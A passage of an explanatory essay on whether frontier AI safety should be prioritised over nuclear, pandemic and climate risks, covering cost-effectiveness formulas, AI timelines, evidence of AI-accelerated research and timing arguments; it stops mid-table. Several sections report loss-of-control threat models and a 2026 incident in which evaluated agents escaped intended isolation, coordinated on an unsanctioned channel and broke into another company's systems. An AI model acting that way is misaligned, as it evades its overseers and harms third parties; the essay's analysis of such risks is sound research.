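# Should frontier AI safety come before other long-run risks? The arguments for acting now and the arguments against

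## What does it mean to call AI safety a priority?

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unlike a program that only plays chess, a single frontier model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers, philanthropists, officials and founders of AI companies argue that making these models safe is among the most urgent work in the world, and that it should come ahead of, or at least alongside, efforts against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some critics doubt that the danger is real, while others accept that it is but would still spend additional money elsewhere.

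### How AI could cause a catastrophe

People who worry about AI on this scale mostly have two routes to harm in mind. One is misuse, in which people use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, for example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, noted that several developers released models with added safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

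The other route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This can happen without a malicious user. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its rules, so they cannot fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent endangered nobody, but a catastrophe would require a system with goals as badly matched to its developers' intentions, enough skill to evade oversight, and a setting that gave it room to act, such as access to cloud computing or an energy grid.

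In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together outside the laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. People halted the agents, so the incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

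AI safety is usually compared with other long-run risks, which analysts judge over decades or a century. Nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people within days. Pandemics arise naturally every few decades, and COVID-19 probably killed more than 20 million people, according to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. An engineered pathogen could spread as easily as COVID-19 and kill a far larger share of those it infects. Climate change will bring floods, famines and fires, but 80,000 Hours interprets the scientific consensus to be that it is unlikely to end civilisation. All of these are global catastrophic risks, which could kill or gravely harm a large share of humanity. Existential risk is a narrower category that covers only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

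### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who calls AI safety a priority may mean that AI risk deserves serious attention, that it deserves attention now, or that it deserves more attention than other risks. The first claim requires only that the chance of disaster be too large to dismiss. The second also requires that something would be lost by waiting. The third requires comparing AI with other risks, so it depends as much on facts about vaccines, missiles and carbon emissions as on facts about AI. A biologist could consistently believe that AI might cause a catastrophe, that work to prevent one should start today, and that the next $10 million should still go to pandemic preparedness.

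The best-known public text on the subject is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signers gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples of dangers to society as a whole, and called for the world to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a global priority alongside" them. This is only the modest claim, since "alongside" puts AI on the list without ranking it. Calling something a priority suggests some present effort, but the statement includes no date, deadline or budget.

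Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed the statement by the time of its release. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. No leader of Meta signed. Some signatories had spent their careers on the other risks, including the climate writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. They could sign without conceding that AI mattered more than their own subjects, which probably helps explain the breadth of the list.

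People almost immediately read more into the sentence. Fortune's reporters described a threat "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics. The organisers had encouraged this reading with the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, made a claim about timing, that it was "not too early" for guardrails, and a claim about relative size, that AI needed the same level of effort the world had given to nuclear risk. These were his own views, since the other signers had endorsed only the sentence.

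80,000 Hours places the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control and the use of AI by dictators to concentrate power, at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. Its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* defines the most pressing problems as those where an extra year of work would achieve the most. A problem can therefore top the list without being the largest in the world or the one that should receive the most money overall.

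### When to work, and what the next dollar buys

Work to prevent a harm may have to begin long before the harm would occur. Climate change is a familiar example, since today's emissions cause damage decades later. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 2045 and adequate safeguards would take 15 years to develop. Work on them would have to begin by 2030, so showing that the danger was nearly two decades away would not show that the work could wait. Conversely, even a close danger gives no reason to pursue a project that would finish too late to matter.

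How much a risk should receive in total is also a different question from where the next dollar should go. A government planning a decade's budget wants to know how much to spend on each risk altogether, while a donor with $10 million wants to know what that sum would add to existing spending. People generally take the best opportunities first, so later money tends to achieve less. 80,000 Hours compares a problem that receives $1 billion a year with one that receives $10 billion. If doubling the effort would solve a tenth of either, the same progress costs ten times as much on the better-funded problem. A donor may therefore be right to give to a problem because it receives little, while agreeing that a larger problem should keep the larger budget.

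### The framework as a formula

Philanthropists and career advisers who make such comparisons often use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky devised it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra dollar.

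For catastrophic risks, a simple version is:

benefit ≈ p × r × log₂(1 + extra/S)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe over some period, r is the share of that risk removed by each doubling of effort, S is current spending and "extra" is the new money. The logarithm counts doublings, and a smaller increase counts as a fraction of one. If spending rises from S to 2S, log₂(2) equals 1 and the risk falls by p × r. The result is a reduction in probability, so comparing two risks this way assumes that both catastrophes would be equally bad. Anyone who disagrees can multiply each line by a weight for severity.

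The numbers in the table are invented. They show the arithmetic for an extra $10 million and are not estimates of anything.

| Invented case | p | r | S | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 2% | $200 million | 0.000042 |
| Pandemics | 1% | 5% | $1 billion | 0.000007 |
| AI, with higher spending | 3% | 2% | $2 billion | 0.000004 |

In the AI row, $10 million is 5 percent of current spending, or about 0.07 of a doubling. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.02 and by 0.07 shows that the money lowers the risk by about 42 in a million. The same sum adds 1 percent to pandemic spending and lowers that risk by about 7 in a million, so it does roughly six times as much good in AI safety. If AI spending rose to $2 billion and nothing else changed, the benefit there would drop to about 4 in a million, and the money would do more good in pandemic work. The ranking would change because other people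 had already paid for the cheaper reductions in AI risk, even though AI was just as dangerous and the work just as effective.

With these inputs, the order flips when AI spending passes $1.2 billion. That figure also gives the best division of a fixed total. Under logarithmic returns, money does the most good when each risk receives funds in proportion to p × r, which here means $6 for AI for every $5 for pandemics. So the ideal budget is split almost evenly, even though the next dollar does six times as much good in AI in the first row of the table.

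A sixfold lead is also weak evidence that one problem should rank above another. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* expresses reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the scores differ by a factor of about 100, and treats a factor of about 30 or less as closer to a toss-up.

### How far to trust it

Much depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt argues that it fits fields with many separate problems of very different difficulty, where workers solve the easy ones first. His examples include drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new US approvals has stayed roughly steady. He expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. It also fails for some single projects. Thomas Kwa defends the assumption for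 many problems in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), but a commenter on the essay argued that increasing spending on the COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither amount could pay to distribute doses to billions of people.

Kwa argues that if returns are roughly logarithmic, r should vary much less between problems than p or S does. If one doubling of effort brings a 10 percent chance of success on a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Few solvable problems look that hard. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and problems that nobody has a plan for solving. People disagree about whether controlling very capable AI is one of these exceptions.

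*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, that 80,000 Hours' definitions give too much weight to how little others spend. This matters because a change in S alone reversed the ranking in the table. S is also hard to measure because it depends on what counts as work on the problem, such as whether to include a company's efforts to stop its chatbot from inventing facts. An analyst could move AI from the first row to the third just by counting more kinds of work. The remedy is to re-estimate r at the same time, because if S includes more work, doubling it adds more work and should remove more of the risk. Public bodies also define "AI safety" differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts South Korea's AI safety institute, whose remit includes loss of control, with its American counterpart, which concentrates on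 risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The formula leaves out timing. A p of 3 percent could be spread evenly over a century or concentrated in five years, and in the second case money that arrives after the five years is too late to reduce the risk. Cotton-Barratt treated timing separately, comparing a dollar spent on research today with a dollar left to earn interest for a year. Research today is the better choice when kB/z is greater than i, where k is tractability, B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total resources already invested and i is the interest rate. The formula also leaves out interactions between risks. If AI helps someone design a pathogen, the resulting deaths belong in both the AI row and the pandemic row, and work that prevents them lowers both risks.

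The value of p is itself uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it could be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds "weak plausibility" in the evidence it reviews. It treats this as grounds for continued monitoring, but warns that overestimating the risk could divert regulators from more immediate harms. The formula takes only a single value for p, so an analyst torn between 6 percent and zero enters 3 percent, just as a colleague who is sure of 3 percent does, although the first has far more to gain from research that would settle the question. In the invented example, AI would rank above pandemics until its p fell from 3 percent to about 0.5 percent, if r stayed the same. But r may change with p. People who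 think AI is dangerous because nobody knows how to control it should enter a high p and a low r, and the two may largely cancel out.

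## How soon could AI become dangerous on this scale?

Whether AI safety deserves attention now depends partly on when AI could cause a catastrophe. Published forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability, called timelines, differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. An AI system might outperform the best researchers inside one company long before most hospitals and factories have changed how they work. The shortest timelines predict the first of these events, and they assume that AI will speed up AI research.

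### How AI research could speed itself up

In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at every such activity could design still better machines. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects this phrase to the current debate. Researchers now usually speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster.

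*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three steps. More capable models do more of the research, which adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if each trip round the loop adds more than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company improves its model by 10 points on some scale, and the better model's help adds another 12. If the same ratio holds, the next rounds add 14.4 and then 17.3. If the better model's help adds only 8 points, the following rounds add 6.4 and 5.1, and all the rounds together never add more than 50. Progress would still continue in the second case, because people would keep hiring researchers and buying chips, but the loop would not keep accelerating it.

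Limited computing power could weaken the loop. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes chips and time. By most outside estimates, the largest training runs last three to four months. A company with ten times as much research labour but the same chips would have many ideas it could not yet test. Economists often model this by treating research output as proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. Under that rule, ten times the labour with the same chips yields only about 3.2 times the output. In more pessimistic models, extra labour adds almost nothing once all the chips are in use.

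Diminishing returns also slow progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. In addition, some improvements give most of their benefit only in very large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient might make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that cannot enlarge its runs would miss most of that gain. Davidson guesses that this effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, but asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

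### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs of this loop at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has become the main evidence for short timelines.

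METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It measured improvement with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

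If AI has nearly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and better algorithms use that power more efficiently. If each supplied half of past growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Under the square-root rule, research labour must then have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

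That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends on the assumed rule and people often judge their own productivity poorly. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR drew a more modest conclusion in one of its *Notes*. Anthropic had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

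Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public, which would give it a reason to welcome signs of rapid progress. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

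The acceleration may also have a more ordinary cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, companies began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed on the forum LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's models produced that jump and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so perhaps the same change in method reached Anthropic later. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. A one-off change in method would leave progress on a steeper but straight line, whereas a strong feedback loop should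 make the line keep bending upwards, but the two are hard to tell apart from one year of noisy scores.

### How the forecasts have moved

Older surveys of AI researchers gave much later dates. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 researchers who responded collectively gave an even chance of this by about 2061, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). A similar survey in 2022 gave about 2060. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave 2047. The same respondents gave 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between their answers to such similar questions suggests that few respondents had a settled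 date in mind.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, updates its AI timelines every few months. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's dates barely changed in August.

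METR's report sharply changed these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

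Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several methods:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the help |
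| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the productivity gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | The July date assumes that all the speed-up came in the past year |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | During 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
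| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast |

The 1.7 in the last row is the forecasters' reading of METR's report. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly that number. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a large surprise is a good reason to doubt the old model and also a reason to check the new measurement. The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on evidence from the same company, so they are not six independent confirmations. If AI has sped up progress by much less than 1.7 times, several of the dates would move later. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

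Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Much of this movement followed the METR report, so the number of people who changed their minds adds little to the evidence. In February 2026, before the report, Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and estimated that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research in about 2032.

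### The break in OpenAI's training record

Later in November, OpenAI released data on a different measure, how well its models predict text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, a stage called pretraining. The model's average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely answers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives these scores for the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

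*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

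The steep part of the line covers less than a year, and the long flat part before it makes the ratio look dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, explains the steep rise without assuming that AI sped up the research. In this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research, and the computing power it had built up, within a few months. A catch-up of this kind would be fast but would not keep accelerating.

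Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because OpenAI had given o3 far more reinforcement learning. The opposite happened in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but Epoch AI's and METR's capability indices did not. To explain this gap, METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The data therefore support the view that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

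### What has already gone wrong

The forecasts of AI capability matter more if capable systems also act against their developers' wishes, because a more capable system is not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's agents did act this way in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which began as a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and together achieved what they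 could not have achieved alone.

The incident shows that agents can get round the isolation their developer intended and attack another company. But OpenAI had directed these agents to practise hacking, and they did not have to survive a determined attempt to shut them down. A lasting loss of control would be much harder to bring about.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, five months before the intrusion, that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. OpenAI's steep improvement in pretraining began that same month, so their judgement does not cover the models that followed. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early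 warning.

### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that escapes human control.

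Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting those products adopted. Laboratories can invent quickly, but the later stages depend on customers, workers, regulators and institutions. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work, which took decades. Caution also slows adoption where mistakes can kill. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After experiences like that, institutions demand evidence from real use, which more computing power cannot produce quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, so a surprising new ability does not by itself refute their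 argument.

Recursive self-improvement is harder for them to account for, as Narayanan acknowledges. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break. After Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI had automated, he argued that the chart did not imply that an intelligence explosion was anywhere close. Delegating a task to AI does not fully automate it, automating every task does not automate the process that connects them, and automating that process does not necessarily speed up progress.

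Software engineering is Narayanan's main precedent. Many teams now let AI write almost all their code, yet they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it remains unclear how much its users have gained. Science is a second cautionary example, because individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. Narayanan predicts that people will keep doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI, such as noticing that a project has taken a wrong turn. That work would limit the pace of research and give people many chances to intervene.

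Epoch AI has tested how close current models come to replacing its staff. It gave them real assignments, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65 percent on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious flaw in a system that had to judge and improve its own research.

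Those weaknesses are the ones Narayanan would expect, but the gap may not last. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent in October, and its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged about 82 percent in November. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain in a few weeks. But a model with an average near the standard may still lack a skill that doing better on the other parts can't make up for.

### Which observations would favour each side

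In 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up AI companies' research by 2026. METR's report supports that prediction, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implied that benchmark scores would rise faster than the quality of finished work, and Epoch AI's results support this. Both findings can be true because METR's headline figure comes from benchmarks with well-defined answers, while Epoch AI graded open-ended assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, but their scores on those assignments differed by 17 points.

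For the same reason, METR's report is weaker evidence against the slower view than its headline suggests. Anthropic's researchers could be writing code and running experiments far faster while still choosing which experiments matter. The short timelines depend on AI making that choice too. Davidson thinks the evidence already rules out the strongest claims that a chip shortage would prevent acceleration, but the shortage could still limit research later, when labour is even more plentiful. Useful evidence would therefore include the pace of progress at a company whose computing power had stopped growing, or a research programme that went well for months without human direction. On Anthropic's scale of automation, the share of research tasks at the highest level was still zero when Narayanan commented on it. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods imply that it should be above zero by the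 end of 2027.

Slow adoption offers only partial protection. It delays any danger that depends on millions of businesses handing decisions to AI, and it keeps AI out of many of the factories, power stations and armed forces that a hostile system might use. But the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own test, so it didn't depend on any business adopting them. Recursive self-improvement would also begin inside an AI company, which could train several generations of models, each better at research than the last, while most of its customers were still learning to use an old one.

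Narayanan accepts that control could break down in such a closed process, and therefore considers "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement without people in the loop, a better target for regulation than computing power. The forecasts of 2027 and "decades" conflict less than they seem to, since the first could be right about research inside a few companies and the second about the wider economy. The number of points at which a person must still approve or redirect an AI company's research is a better guide to the risk of losing control than the number of businesses that use AI.

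## Why work on AI safety now instead of waiting?

Someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years could start work on safety today or wait until the systems and their faults are easier to see. Waiting can be the better choice even when the risk is large. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the considerations on both sides.

### Seeing the problem better later

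Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the main risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

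Other kinds of work lose value with delay. Correcting a field's direction does more good early, when more of the work still lies ahead. People who train early can use their skills for more years, and an hour spent recruiting people early might bring in a hundred hours of their work later. Ord guessed that early work of this kind could be worth ten times as much. He advised people worried about existential risk to spend the next decade mainly on finding the right direction, building skills and growing in number, and to leave most research on particular risks until after that. He made an exception for early research with indirect benefits, such as finding out whether a risk was credible or persuading academics to take it seriously.

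This advice depended on when advanced AI was expected. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, so someone who accepted all of his 2014 reasoning, including the long timeline, would be shifting towards direct work by now.

### Work that money cannot hurry

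Some projects have stages that must be done in order, a property Ord calls serial depth. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, so hiring ten times as many builders does not finish the building in a tenth of the time. Safety research may be similar. A team might need a reliable way to detect deception in a model before it could test a method of training deception away, and a company would need those test results before it could rely on the method. If each of the three stages took three years, a project begun at the start of 2027 would finish at the end of 2035, however large its budget.

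Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others. The business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years, and he could not say how far ahead research on AI needed to start. AI assistants may also shorten each stage, although they would probably make the danger arrive sooner too.

Laws also take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. If lawmakers wait to start, the harm may happen before they finish, although rules written early may be for the wrong technology.

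William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, expects this mismatch to get worse. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI could speed up technology without speeding up governments, and illustrated this by imagining the past hundred years compressed into ten. The bombing of Hiroshima would then come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought its leaders would probably have acted more aggressively with 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days. If technology accelerates like this, officials' best chance to deliberate will be before the acceleration starts.

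Choices that are hard to reverse also need early thought. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies that other people download. A government might hand important decisions to AI systems with hastily chosen goals and then be unable to take back control. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people cannot always leave such problems for future AI systems to solve. But irreversibility is mainly a reason to postpone a choice and study it first. Laws and agencies can also be hard to undo, so this argument supports early research more clearly than early regulation.

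### Why early dates deserve extra weight

Ord's 2014 advice assumed a rough date for AI's arrival. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what people should do when they do not know the date. If AI arrives early, only the people already working on its dangers can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort than if it arrives late, after many others have had time to join.

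Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years, or by about 2035, with work aimed at its arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed logarithmic returns, as in the formula for comparing risks, so a problem that will eventually receive ten times as much work gains only a tenth as much from each extra unit. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is:

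relative value = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work done by the time AI arrives. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave guesses with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By this estimate, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

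Multiplying the lowest individual guesses gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work today helps mainly by attracting more work later. This model favoured late arrival by about 1.5 to 1. He concluded that the two kinds of work were roughly similar in value, with a weak case for paying more attention to early arrival.

The probabilities behind the 0.22 are now out of date. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the first model would favour early work by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. Some of those medians have surely changed too. Many more people now work on near-term systems, which should lower the factor of 10. But with even odds, that factor would have to fall below about 0.7 before the first model favoured late arrival.

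### Two risks of the same size

Timing matters even when the dates are certain. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts asteroids, which are about equally likely to strike in any year, with climate change, whose largest effects are probably further away.

Two hypothetical risks each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years. The first has a constant hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before, of about 0.1 percent, since 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95. The second has a hazard rate of about 1 percent for each of the next five years and zero after that.

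Suppose a safety programme takes five years to mature and then halves the remaining risk. By then, about half a percentage point of the first risk has passed and 4.5 points remain, so the programme removes about 2.2 points. None of the second risk remains, so the programme does not reduce it. The table shows these results in percentage points and adds a risk that falls in years six to ten, and a quick measure that takes one year to set up and removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

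| When the 5% risk falls | Slow programme, begun today | Slow programme, begun a year later | Quick measure, begun today |
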